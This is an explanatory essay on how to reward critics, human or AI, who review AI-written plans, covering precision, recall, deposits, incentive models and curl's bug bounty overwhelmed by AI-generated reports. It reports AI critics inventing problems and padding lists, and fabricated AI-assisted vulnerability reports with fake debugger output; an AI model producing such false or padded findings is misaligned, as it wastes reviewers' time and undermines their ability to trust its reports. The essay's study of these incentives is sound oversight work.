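# Rewarding critics of AI plans for real flaws rather than noise

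## What a critic of an AI plan does and how its findings are judged

AI systems now write plans for people to approve, such as the steps for rebuilding a piece of software or moving an organisation's data from one computer system to another. A critic is a person or a second AI model that looks for flaws in such a plan before anyone carries it out. The critic sends its findings, each a claim that something specific is wrong, to a human reviewer, who has limited time to approve, change or reject the plan. If every claimed flaw earns a reward, the reviewer gets many trivial or false objections, but if none does, the critic may barely look. Software companies that buy reports of security holes, courts that award lawyers' fees and AI laboratories that train models to criticise have all faced versions of this problem.

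Programmers already approve plans of this kind. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, has a plan mode that blocks edits until the user approves a plan, according to *Choose a permission mode*. The code editor Cursor has an equivalent *Plan mode*, which opens the plan as a file that the user can rewrite before clicking a button to start the work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers check the plan because reading all the code afterwards takes much more effort. Checking the plan instead works only if the AI system follows it, which the developers assume it will. A plan can also be too general to reveal some mistakes. In an example from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch a wrong value in a single command.

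People do not review plans especially well without help. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Letting people edit the plan helped when it was imperfect, though in some tasks their edits made it worse. Editing did not teach them when to trust the result, and the researchers suggest this was probably because wrong plans looked plausible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who read through an AI system's list of steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A hospital's IT manager might do better than these participants but faces the same problem, and a critic can help by pointing out where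 to look.

### Material flaws, nitpicks and false alarms

Take an invented example. A hospital wants to move its patient records to a new system, and an AI system writes the plan for the move. The plan has 4 material flaws, meaning real flaws serious enough that the reviewer would change the plan or the decision because of them:

- Drug allergies that staff typed into free-text notes will not carry over.
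- The plan merges any two records with the same name and date of birth, which will sometimes join two different patients.
- The old system goes off on the night of the move, with no way back if the new one fails.
- The emergency department's separate database does not appear in the plan at all.

The same plan has two steps numbered 14. A critic who reports this is right, but the finding is a nitpick because the reviewer will not care. Another critic reports that the plan lacks a backup, although step 9 is one. That finding is a false alarm, meaning it describes a flaw the plan does not have.

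The missing rollback and the forgotten database are omissions, so nothing written in the plan looks wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used AI-written plans with deliberate errors, including a missing essential step. The errors were chosen because they could plausibly come from misreading the task, so that participants had to think about the plan to notice them.

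The best measurements of how findings sort into these kinds come from scientific peer review, where critics also send objections to someone who must decide. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Human referees wrote some of the criticisms and AI models wrote the rest. The scientists judged first whether each criticism was correct, then, only if it was, whether it was significant, and last whether the critic had given enough evidence. Correctness came first because a nonexistent flaw has no importance to rate.

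Two AI criticisms from that study show the difference between a false alarm and a true but immaterial finding. The first was that a paper on future air pollution in China had failed to correct for a known bias in climate models, but the paper included a calibration procedure for that bias. The second was that a particle physics paper did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. This was true, but physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, routinely keep such material in-house, and the expert called the comment irrelevant. The most common complaint in the study was that AI critics had missed a field's norms in this way.

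Whether a flaw is material depends on the decision at stake. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, also judge validity first, and call a concern about a paper "major" only if resolving it could change the validity, scope or support of a principal claim, alter the reading of a central result, or affect the credibility of the main evaluation. For a plan, the corresponding test is whether the reviewer would do anything differently because of the flaw. When Kim and colleagues had a second scientist rate the same criticisms, the two agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time but on significance only 59.9%. Some of that gap arises because the scale had three levels for significance and two for correctness, but a gap remains after correcting for chance agreement. Rewarding only material flaws therefore relies on the judgement that experts make less consistently.

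A finding is also judged by whether the reviewer can check it. Confirming a finding, which means establishing whether it is real and how serious it is, takes time that the reviewer may not have. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as valid only if a given checker, working within a fixed budget, upholds it using the evidence the critic supplied. A true finding that the checker cannot confirm within the budget is therefore invalid. The definition does allow a critic to claim that a step is too vague or too poorly justified for anyone to verify within the budget, which is a useful kind of finding for plans.

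### Precision and recall

A critic's precision is the share of its findings that are material flaws, and its recall is the share of the material flaws present that it finds. Suppose three critics examine the hospital plan, and the reviewer has time to check 10 findings and picks them at random.

| Critic | Findings sent | Material flaws among them | Precision | Recall | Findings checked | Material flaws the reviewer can expect to find |
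|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 75% | 10 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 50% | 75% | 6 | 3 |

A and C found the same number of the plan's flaws, but on average the reviewer learns of four times as many from C. When the reviewer checks ten of A's findings, there is a 41% chance that none is material and only about a 1% chance that all three material ones are among them. B's single finding is still more useful to the reviewer than A's list, and it leaves nine of the ten checks unused.

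Random picking is the pessimistic assumption. If A had listed its three material flaws first, the reviewer would have found them in the first three checks, but precision as defined here would be the same. Ranking flaws by importance is a separate skill, and current AI critics do not reliably have it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents wrote papers on two unpublished research questions and revised them using AI reviews. The reviews included the flaws that human experts considered most damning, but also numerous minor concerns, and the agents gave them all similar weight. This evidence comes from only two papers, and a human reading the reviews might have sorted the concerns better than the agents did.

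A critic has a reason to send a long list, because long lists catch more flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that the more claims a model made about a program, the more likely it was to catch a given bug, but also to include a nitpick or an invented problem. They asked human raters about bugs caught, nitpicks and invented problems separately, because it is hard to settle with a single score whether a critique that finds one serious bug and makes one false claim is better than a critique that makes two accurate quibbles.

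Longer lists are not always worse, however. Kim and colleagues tested twelve AI models on a benchmark in which a finding counts towards precision if it is correct, significant and well supported. Recall is the share of good human criticisms that the AI critic also raised, rather than the share of all the flaws in the paper. A model judged the findings in place of the scientists. GPT-5.4 reached 94% precision and 27% recall when limited to five findings per paper. When the limit was raised to fifteen, it reported about twice as many findings, and its recall rose to 42% while its precision stayed at 95%. But a longer list came with little extra recall in a comparison of two tools that both ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The first reported about 5 findings per paper, with 71% precision and 39% recall, and the second reported about 19, with 58% precision and 41% recall, though the tools differed in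 other ways too.

That substitution points to a general difficulty with recall, which can be computed only if someone knows how many flaws the plan has. Nobody knows that for a real plan, and we know Critic C's recall is 75% only because the hospital is fictional. Researchers avoid this problem by using errors that an author has confirmed, or by planting flaws themselves. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that no model Son and colleagues tested in 2025 got above 21.1% recall or 6.1% precision on SPOT, a set of 91 author-confirmed errors in 83 published papers. Those models are now old, and locating one specific confirmed error is harder than raising a fair criticism, but the results do show that a critic like A was realistic.

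Zhang and colleagues come closest to showing how a critic might move from A towards C. They compared systems on 271 papers and counted separately the papers where a system missed a major flaw and those where it made an unjustified major allegation. Giving an existing AI reviewer about three times the computation to keep searching raised the number of concerns per paper from 17.6 to 21.9. The share of papers with a missed flaw fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.7%, while the share with an unjustified allegation rose from 15.5% to 17.3%. Their own system used the same computation to re-examine its existing concerns against the paper before searching for more. It reported 12.9 concerns per paper, missed flaws in 12.5% of papers and made unjustified allegations in 8.1%. The judges were again AI models, so the result still needs to be checked by people.

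### What one finding is worth

Precision and recall leave out the costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula that includes them, written in December 2025 for an AI code reviewer at OpenAI. The value of showing someone a finding is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

where P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right. Suppose that a material flaw in the hospital plan, if caught, saves 20 hours of repair, that checking any finding takes half an hour, and that each false alarm wastes a further hour. Suppose also, to keep things simple, that every finding is either a material flaw or a false alarm, so that P(correct) is the critic's precision, p. The value of a finding in hours is then 20p − 0.5 − (1 − p), or 21p − 1.5. It reaches zero when p is 1.5/21, a little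 over 7%.

Critic A, at 7.5%, barely clears this threshold. A reviewer with time to check all forty findings would save 60 hours on the three real flaws, spend 20 on checking and lose 37 to false alarms, gaining 3 hours overall. Checking C's six findings gains 54 hours, and checking B's single one gains 19.5. Positive value is also a weak test when time is short, because half an hour spent on one of A's findings could have gone to one of C's.

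If the critic reports a nitpick that saves 1 hour instead of a material flaw, the value becomes p − 0.5 − (1 − p), or 2p − 1.5, and the break-even point rises to 75%. If the nitpick saves less time than it takes to check, reporting it loses time even when it is certainly true. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook, which they think may not be worth mentioning.

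They concluded that precision should come first for their tool because developers bypass a noisy one, and they accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange. That choice suits everyday code better than it suits the hospital. If missing an allergy flaw would result in 500 lost hours, the break-even precision falls to about 0.3%, and even critic A's list becomes well worth reading. If confirming a finding instead takes a four-hour trial run, the original 7% becomes 24%. The formula also counts only the findings that a critic sends, so B is not penalized for the three flaws it missed. It treats each finding separately, which leaves out any trust lost over a run of false alarms.

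### Three ways to pay a critic

Anyone who wants findings worth checking has to give the critic a reason to produce them. A company may offer a bounty to outsiders who report a security hole, and a court may award a legal fee to a lawyer whose objection improved a settlement. When a laboratory trains a critic model, the training procedure gives each critique a reward, a number that makes similar critiques more or less likely in future. In each case, the critic's reward depends on something that the company, court or laboratory can observe.

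*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the reward function, which defines what earns reward in training, to a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. Economists have long studied contracts that don't cover everything the principal cares about, and the paper argues that reward functions are unavoidably incomplete in the same way. The analogy is limited because a model in training, unlike a bounty hunter, can't leave for work that pays better, and because the reward changes the model itself.

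In both cases the payer can't easily observe what it wants to pay for. The hospital can see at once that A sent 40 findings and C sent 6, but someone has to check the findings to learn that each list contains 3 worth having. Paying a fixed sum per finding avoids that work, but A then receives more than six times as much as C.

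## Why paying per flaw brings noise and paying nothing brings little searching

Suppose the hospital stops paying for every finding and pays only for those that its IT manager accepts. A critic with a possible flaw in hand must then decide whether to send it. Let q be the chance that the reviewer accepts the finding, b the payment for an accepted finding, d what the critic loses on a rejected one, and c the cost of writing it up. Sending the finding makes sense when

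q × b − (1 − q) × d > c

If an accepted finding earns $500, a weak one with a 2% chance of acceptance earns $10 on average. If writing it up takes $25 worth of the critic's time, the critic is better off dropping it. But if a language model drafts it for $1, the critic gains $9 on average by sending it, and more by sending hundreds like it. The hospital can respond by asking for a $20 deposit with each finding and refunding it only if the finding is accepted.

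| Finding | Chance of acceptance (q) | Cost of writing (c) | Loss on rejection (d) | Average gain from sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, written by hand | 2% | $25 | $0 | −$15 |
| Weak, written by a model | 2% | $1 | $0 | $9 |
| Weak, written by a model, with a deposit | 2% | $1 | $20 | −$10.60 |
| Careful | 60% | $100 | $0 | $200 |
| Careful, with a deposit | 60% | $100 | $20 | $192 |

The deposit makes weak findings lose money and costs the careful critic only $8 on average. Without it, fifty weak findings cost $50 to write and bring in about $500. If checking each one takes half an hour, the reviewer spends 25 hours to confirm one real flaw, and the critic pays for none of that time.

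Rearranging the inequality shows that a finding is worth sending if its chance of acceptance is at least (c + d) / (b + d). With no deposit, this threshold is 5% when writing a finding costs $25 and 0.2% when it costs $1. At the $1 cost, a $20 deposit raises the threshold back to about 4%, replacing most of the filtering that the labour of writing used to do. Increasing the payment to $5,000 with the same deposit lowers the threshold to 0.4%, so a payer who offers more to attract better critics also has to ask for a larger deposit.

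The right deposit depends on how much a false alarm burdens the reviewer. In the earlier hospital example, a finding was worth checking only if it had at least a 7% chance of being right. If writing up a finding takes no effort and the payment is $500, a deposit of about $38 gives critics a reason to submit only findings that meet that threshold. This assumes that critics know their chances of being right and that reviewers judge correctly. A critic who mistakes a 2% chance for a 50% one will still submit the finding, and a reviewer who wrongly rejects good findings will make careful critics lose their deposits.

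Some bounty platforms, which connect software companies with outsiders who look for security holes, have begun to charge researchers deposits. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that one platform, Cantina, keeps the deposit if a report is spam or low-effort AI output but returns it if the researcher was wrong in good faith. The refund protects careful researchers, but someone has to judge whether a mistake was made in good faith.

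Their own model suggests that charging people to take part can backfire. Attackers who hunt for the same holes never use the platform, so the charge reduces only the number of researchers who would have reported them. In the main calculation, a higher cost of taking part cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to about 9. The company ends up worse off unless handling reports is so expensive that the savings from receiving fewer of them outweigh the losses from extra break-ins. However, the model contains no low-quality reports, so it leaves out the main benefit a deposit is supposed to bring.

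### What a count of flaws misses

Even a well-chosen deposit doesn't deter nitpicks. In the inequality, q is the chance that the reviewer accepts a finding, and reviewers tend to accept a nitpick because it is true. A report that the hospital plan has two steps numbered 14 might have a 95% chance of acceptance. At $500 per accepted finding, with a $1 writing cost and the $20 deposit, that report earns $473 on average, more than twice what the careful critic makes. The scheme therefore gives critics a reason to proofread the plan instead of checking how it handles drug allergies.

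*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the general version of this problem. It models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Extra pay for a measurable task draws attention away from the others. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of worse quality, or neglected machines. Teachers paid by their students' test scores may do less to teach curiosity and writing.

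The harder it is to measure the other parts of a job, the weaker the reward for the measurable part should be. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even when the employer has a good measure of part of the work. A payer can easily count a critic's accepted findings, but cannot easily measure how hard the critic looked for omissions in the plan.

The same model suggests two other remedies. An employer can split the job, giving one worker the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another the rest on steadier pay. A hospital could pay one critic per error to check step numbers and field names, and employ another to look for what the plan leaves out. An employer can also restrict the competing activity when it cannot reward the important one. A cap on the number of findings does this, because a critic limited to five has to use one of them to report a nitpick.

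Software companies ran into this problem with their own testers. *Don't Use Bug Counts to Measure Testers* (Kaner, 1999) describes a product that managers were too eager to release. Kaner assigned one especially talented tester to look only for "showstoppers", defects serious enough to block the release. That tester reported as few as four bugs a month, while each of the eleven others reported roughly 25 to 150. The team delayed the release for six months by finding at least one showstopper a week. In most weeks he found one of them, and often it was the only one. At $50 per bug, he would have earned $200 in a four-bug month, while his colleagues would have earned between $1,250 and $7,500.

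In another case that Kaner describes, two testers had found surprisingly few bugs in a risky part of a program, and the team worried that they had missed some. A senior tester spent five weeks on the same part, found about five bugs, and reported that the first two had done good work. Partly because of this, the company shipped a day early and got few complaints. His work was useful mostly because it showed there was little to find, and a payment per bug would barely have rewarded that. It would also barely reward a critic who checks the hospital plan thoroughly and reports one flaw, since that report could look the same as one from a critic who stopped after finding the first flaw.

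Kaner lists problems that arise when managers count the bugs testers report. Testers file minor bugs, near-duplicates and quibbles about design, and they run quick tests instead of slow ones that might find something important. They stop helping each other, because coaching a colleague takes time away from finding bugs. Programmers begin to doubt the reports, since they know the tester has a reason to inflate the count. These are one consultant's observations, and he doesn't measure how often each problem occurs.

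Rejecting bad reports does not remove the incentive to pad the count. *Larry's rules of software engineering 2*, a Microsoft developer's blog post, describes testers whose reviews depend on how many bugs they report, excluding those that developers close as "won't fix" or "by design". A tester who sees a spelling mistake and a misaligned box in the same window can still file two bugs instead of one. The developer calls this harmless and thinks the trouble starts with reports of things that aren't real bugs. Excluding closed reports also gives testers a reason to argue with developers who close them, because the testers lose credit.

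### Why a flat fee buys little searching

The hospital could avoid the noise by paying the critic a flat fee, or nothing, but the critic would then have little reason to search. The inequality describes a critic who already has a finding, but the critic must first decide whether to look for one. Suppose a day of looking has a 50% chance of producing the careful finding from the table, which is worth $192 after writing costs and the deposit. That day is then worth up to $96 to the critic. Under a flat fee it is worth nothing, because the critic gets the same money either way. A $1,000 fee buys no more searching than a $10 one, unless the payer can observe the work or the critic wants to be hired again.

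Fixed wages work in ordinary jobs partly because managers observe the work, if imperfectly. Kaner judged testers by reading their reports and talking to them and their colleagues. A reviewer who has an hour to approve a plan can do little of that to judge an outside critic.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, analyse another option, tying the investigator's pay to the decision that follows. Their main result is that hiring two investigators to argue opposite sides costs less than hiring one neutral investigator to look at both. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, set out a simple version of the model. A decision maker can move in either of two directions or keep to the present course. Evidence for only one side moves the decision that way, while evidence for both sides or neither leaves it unchanged. The contract can tie pay only to the decision, not to effort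 or the evidence itself.

Suppose the hospital has decided to try the new system in one department but could still cancel the trial or extend it to every department. Searching for evidence for either change costs an investigator $100 and succeeds 40% of the time. A neutral investigator is paid whenever the evidence changes the decision. Searching one side earns that payment 40% of the time. Searching both earns it 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because the decision changes only if exactly one search succeeds.

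The second search therefore costs $100 and adds only 8 percentage points to the chance of payment, so it is worthwhile only if the payment is at least $1,250. At $1,250, the hospital pays $600 on average for $200 worth of work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no payment of this kind would get an investigator to search both sides, because the second search would cancel the result of the first at least as often as it produced a result on its own. An investigator who could stop after the first success would always stop, because a second search could only cancel that result.

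Hiring two advocates avoids this problem. One is paid only if the hospital cancels, and the other only if it extends. Each is paid when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time, so a payment of about $417 covers the cost of searching on average. The hospital pays them $200 in total on average.

For a critic of a plan, this means a reward when the reviewer changes the plan or the decision because of a finding. A flaw is material when it causes such a change, so nitpicks earn nothing, which is an advantage over paying for every accepted finding. Beniers and colleagues show that when both advocates search at the same time, one may give up after the other finds something early, unless the payer also rewards advocates when the decision stays the same. Letting the second advocate start after the first has finished removes the need for that extra payment, because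 the payer can set the second reward according to what the first found. An AI system that writes a plan before the critic sees it already works in this order.

The weak point is the assumption that investigators can neither forge nor hide evidence, since a critic of an AI plan can do both. A serious-sounding false alarm that the reviewer doesn't have time to check will change the decision and earn the reward. A critic paid only for changes also has no reason to mention that step 9 of the plan already provides the backup another critic thinks is missing. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) find a similar trade-off among advisers who want the same outcome as the decision maker but hold different beliefs about the facts. The more an adviser disagrees with the decision maker, the harder the adviser searches, but the less they reveal of what they find.

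### Punishing only the flaws that a critic misses

A payer might instead leave findings unrewarded and penalise the critic for any missed flaw that turns up later. Governments do something like this with banks, which must report transactions that look like money laundering. When *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) modelled the arrangement, American authorities fined banks for failing to report laundering but never for reporting an innocent customer. According to the paper, one mistaken report named Bob Dole, a former leader of the US Senate.

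The model's numbers are invented. One transaction in ten is laundering. A bank can examine a transaction for $50, and the examination raises a warning for 90% of laundering transactions and 10% of honest ones. Reporting a transaction costs another $100. The government catches 5% of the laundering that banks don't report, and fines the bank each time. Half of the transactions with a warning are laundering, compared with about 1.2% of those without one.

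If the fine is below about $15,000, the bank saves money by not examining anything. Between $15,000 and $164,000, it examines every transaction and reports those with a warning, so a reported transaction has a 50% chance of being laundering. Above $164,000, it also reports transactions without a warning, because even their 1.2% chance of being laundering is too expensive to ignore. A reported transaction then has a 10% chance of being laundering, the same as the government's estimate before it read any reports. In the model, the government then catches no more launderers than it would if banks reported nothing, and its investigation costs are the same, but the banks also pay for examining and reporting.

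Making reports cheaper to write makes this worse. If a report costs $1 instead of $100, a fine of only $1,640 is enough to make the bank report transactions it has examined and found unsuspicious. But the bank won't pay the $50 to examine a transaction until the fine reaches about $10,000, so no fine makes it both examine transactions and report selectively. Takáts proves the general condition that reporting must not be too cheap compared with examining, and proposes a fee on each report along with lower fines. With a $19 fee in this example, fines between about $12,000 and $33,000 again make the bank examine transactions and report selectively. The fee serves a similar purpose to the deposit in the submission inequality, except that the bank also pays it on good reports.

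The evidence on real banks is mixed. Takáts notes that American fines and reports had both risen over the previous decade while prosecutions for laundering fell, and that regulators had complained of "defensive filing". Other changes over that decade could explain some of this pattern. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares Italian banks before and after inspections with banks that had none. Inspections led to more reports, and not only low-quality ones. This is consistent with the model, in which stronger enforcement improves reporting until it becomes excessive, but it suggests that a payer can punish missed flaws more heavily than the fable implies before the reports stop being useful.

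A critic who fears blame for any missed flaw but faces no penalty for false alarms is in the same position as the bank. So is a critique model that is rewarded in training for every planted flaw it finds and never penalised for reporting flaws that don't exist.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

These models assume that critics are motivated only by money, but many bug hunters search without it. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) reports that some bounty programs offer no money and rely on hackers wanting to build a reputation. Oyama and colleagues add the reputation a researcher gains to the payment in their calculation, and the same change to the submission inequality makes searching worthwhile even when b is zero. They also cite an estimate by Sridhar and Ng, based on more than 3,800 monthly records of HackerOne programs, that the supply of reports responds only weakly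 to the size of the bounty. Money still has some effect, since other research cited in *Given Enough Eyeballs* found that programs with higher rewards receive more reports.

Reputation and pride also act as a deposit. A well-regarded researcher loses some of each when a company rejects a careless report, even if the company charges nothing. This deposit is smallest for the critics most likely to send weak findings, such as new accounts with no reputation to lose and automated programs with no pride at stake.

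Some critics need the plan to work, so they have good reason to search without being paid and little reason to pad their list of flaws. A nurse in the hospital's emergency department will notice that the plan omits the department's database and will report it, because the nurse has to treat patients the morning after the move. Such critics also know things that an outside critic would have to find out. But they notice mainly what affects their own work, so nobody in the emergency department is likely to check how the plan merges duplicate records.

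Artificial intelligence makes it easier to search for flaws and to write reports about them. Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, told its users that its queue of reports had grown by 334% in three weeks, and the open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that when possible flaws become easy to produce, the valuable reports are those that include a reliable way to reproduce the problem, an account of how serious it is and guidance on fixing it. A count of possible flaws then measures only how much a system produces.

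A model in training doesn't sell its time, but a similar calculation applies to it. Suppose training gives a reward of b for a correct finding, subtracts d for a wrong one, and doesn't otherwise penalize writing. The best policy is then to report any finding whose chance of being right is above d / (b + d). With no penalty for wrong findings, the model should report anything with any chance at all. With a penalty of one for every thirteen of reward, it should report anything with more than about a 7% chance, the figure from the hospital example, provided that it can estimate its own chances.

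Cheap searching also makes the flat fee less of a problem, because a reviewer can run a critic model for a few dollars and doesn't need to give it an incentive to search. But running a model for longer doesn't guarantee a good search, as Zhang and colleagues found with their AI reviewer of scientific papers. Some flaws also can't be found in the text the model reads. Learning that the emergency department keeps its own database may take a phone call, and someone still needs a reason to make it.

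## Bug bounties: paying only for confirmed flaws

Software makers that run bug bounties pay outsiders only for security holes the makers can confirm. The curl project has been unusually open about its bounty. Curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with about 30 billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, who has led the project for almost thirty years, checks many of the reports himself and has published the counts over time.

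### From report to payment

curl opened its bounty in April 2019 through HackerOne, a company that runs such programs for others. A researcher filed a report that only the researcher and curl's security team could see. By October 2024 the team had received 477 reports, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*, and it typically replied within an hour.

The team then had to check each report by reading the code, trying to trigger the problem and questioning the researcher, which typically took 36 hours for a genuine report. The team confirmed 73 reports as vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that put curl's users at risk, and 92 as ordinary bugs. Another 311 described nothing that needed fixing, and one was still open. If these had been findings about a plan, about 15% would have been material flaws and 65% false alarms. The remaining 19% resemble nitpicks because they were true but earned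 no reward, although curl does fix such bugs.

Vulnerabilities can be hard to distinguish from ordinary bugs. In March 2022 a researcher reported that a malicious server could close a connection in the middle of a message and leave curl in a loop that, by default, never ended. Stenberg (2022), in *This busy-loop is not a security issue*, agreed that it was a terribly annoying bug. But a server can always stall a transfer forever, so the loop seriously affected only applications that already allowed endless transfers. He decided that it was not a vulnerability, and the researcher disagreed.

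The team graded the severity of each vulnerability it accepted, and the grade set the payment. A low-severity flaw earned about $500, a medium one $2,500 and a high one almost $5,000. The top reward was $10,000 for a critical flaw. "That's why every report is labeled critical", Stenberg told a conference in early 2026, as Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI*. Researchers usually rated their own findings several degrees worse than the team did. Of the 73 vulnerabilities, the team graded three as high and none as critical.

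A bounty program also has to deal with duplicates, and it normally pays only the first person to report a hole. This limits what it spends on bounties, but someone still has to read each duplicate closely enough to recognise it. Duplicates have become common because many people now ask similar AI models to search the same code. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, in submissions that were on average three times as long. Suppose a model can find one hole with a $500 bounty, a hundred people ask it to look, and each report costs $1 to write. If each person has an equal chance of being first, a report earns $5 on average, so all hundred have a reason to submit one. The program then has to read a hundred reports to get one finding.

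curl's team judged the reports, but in later years it did not pay for them. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a donated fund that HackerOne ran, which gave 80% of each award to the researcher and 20% to the project. A company that pays from its own budget saves money whenever it rejects a valid report or grades it too low. curl's team had a small incentive to do the opposite, since each confirmed flaw brought in money. By October 2024 researchers had received $84,260 for 69 vulnerabilities, or about $1,220 each.

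### What it costs to reject a report

curl never paid a reward for a false alarm, but it did pay in time. For years this hardly mattered. Stenberg wrote in 2024 that a large share of rubbish was usually no problem because the team could dismiss most of it within minutes. The expensive reports were long, well written and wrong.

One false report arrived on 28 December 2023 from a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne. It was written in proper English, described a memory error in curl and proposed a fix. Stenberg replied, and nineteen minutes later he had read the code three times and found nothing wrong. He asked the user to explain, and the user supplied several more invented details. Stenberg closed the report that afternoon. In May 2025 another user sent a report that included a working environment and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. The supposedly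 faulty function did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake.

If rejecting each of the 311 empty reports took five minutes, they cost the team about 26 hours over five and a half years. If each had taken three hours, they would have cost about 930. The number of reports and the share confirmed would be the same in both cases, so neither figure reveals how heavy the burden is. The full price of one confirmed flaw is

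reward + (hours per report × cost per hour) / share of reports confirmed

Suppose that a report takes three hours to check and that an hour costs $100. With curl's average reward, the price changes as follows.

| Share confirmed | Reports checked per real flaw | Cost of checking | Reward | Total per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | $2,000 | $1,220 | $3,220 |
| 5% | 20 | $6,000 | $1,220 | $7,220 |
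| 1 in 30 | 30 | $9,000 | $1,220 | $10,220 |

Paying only for valid reports limits spending on rewards, but the amount of checking still depends on how many reports people send. When a model can write a report for $1, a sender with almost no chance of success still gains on average, as the submission inequality showed. Reducing the reward saves at most $1,220 per flaw unless it also discourages bad reports. A company might hire more people to check reports, but most open-source projects cannot. At curl, security reports also take priority over other work, so each false one delays fixes for bugs that users have encountered.

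### curl with and without rewards

The share of reports that curl confirmed barely changed in the first five years. It was 17 of 129 (13%) over two years to spring 2022, and 64 of 415 (15%) by about the start of 2024. Google's rate was similar. In its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, about one in six reports on its generative AI products led to a fix or other protection, close to the rate across its bounty programs.

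In 2025 the number of reports curl received more than doubled, and the confirmed share fell below 5%. The bounty ended with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, 14 more than in October 2024. The team was still confirming about one a month, so the number of real flaws reported seems to have held steady, and almost all the extra reports were noise. Stenberg blamed AI-generated reports. He also thought that reports from people had become worse, presumably because AI had misled them too. He acknowledged that researchers might already have found the easy flaws.

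He tried several remedies before giving up on the rewards. He asked researchers to declare on a form whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Researchers he banned could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming people who sent fabricated reports had some effect, but not enough. curl stopped paying on 31 January 2026, after paying researchers more than $100,000 in all, and moved its reporting form to GitHub.

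On 4 February Stenberg posted that early data suggested ending the bounty might make little difference. By the end of the month he wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flood of reports had "dried out substantially", perhaps partly because of the move to GitHub. GitHub lacked features the team wanted, including a way to publish rejected reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March without bringing back the rewards.

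Reports then arrived at about double the 2025 rate, but the share confirmed rose to 15–16%, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Almost all of the reporters used AI. The unconfirmed reports had changed too. In his weekly email of 11 April 2026, Stenberg counted one vulnerability among seven reports and noted that AI-assisted reports still tended to describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. By November, he had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026, more than in the first five and a half years of the bounty.

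| Period | Rewards | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | Yes | 477 | 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double the earlier rate | Under 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One invited scan, November 2026 | No | 45 in a single email | 11% |

The last row comes from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for security flaws and that curl had asked to join. Its first email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reported that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. It classed 36 (80%) as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining one had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the hole it described. So 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11%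 identified a vulnerability. Earlier in the year, about 43% of reports had been ordinary bugs. Part of the difference arose because curl had raised its standards, so far-fetched problems no longer counted as vulnerabilities.

Two other invited reviews also found few vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a May 2026 scan with Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, only one of which remained after several hours of checking. In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, reviewed curl for a week and reported 22 issues. One of them had become a confirmed vulnerability by the time of Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026. Across the three reviews, 7 of 72 issues were vulnerabilities. The reviewers weren't seeking a bounty from curl, so the low share probably reflects how hard it is to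 judge whether a real defect matters and how thoroughly researchers had already searched the code.

### Other programs in 2026

The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new reports on 27 March 2026. HackerOne said AI-assisted research was speeding up discovery, and it pointed to the balance between findings and projects' capacity to fix them. The fund was still closed in May, according to the news site Blizine (2026). Its closure also stopped rewards at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, as the project announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Node.js had not had a surge of reports like curl's, but it lost its rewards because it shared a funder with projects that had.

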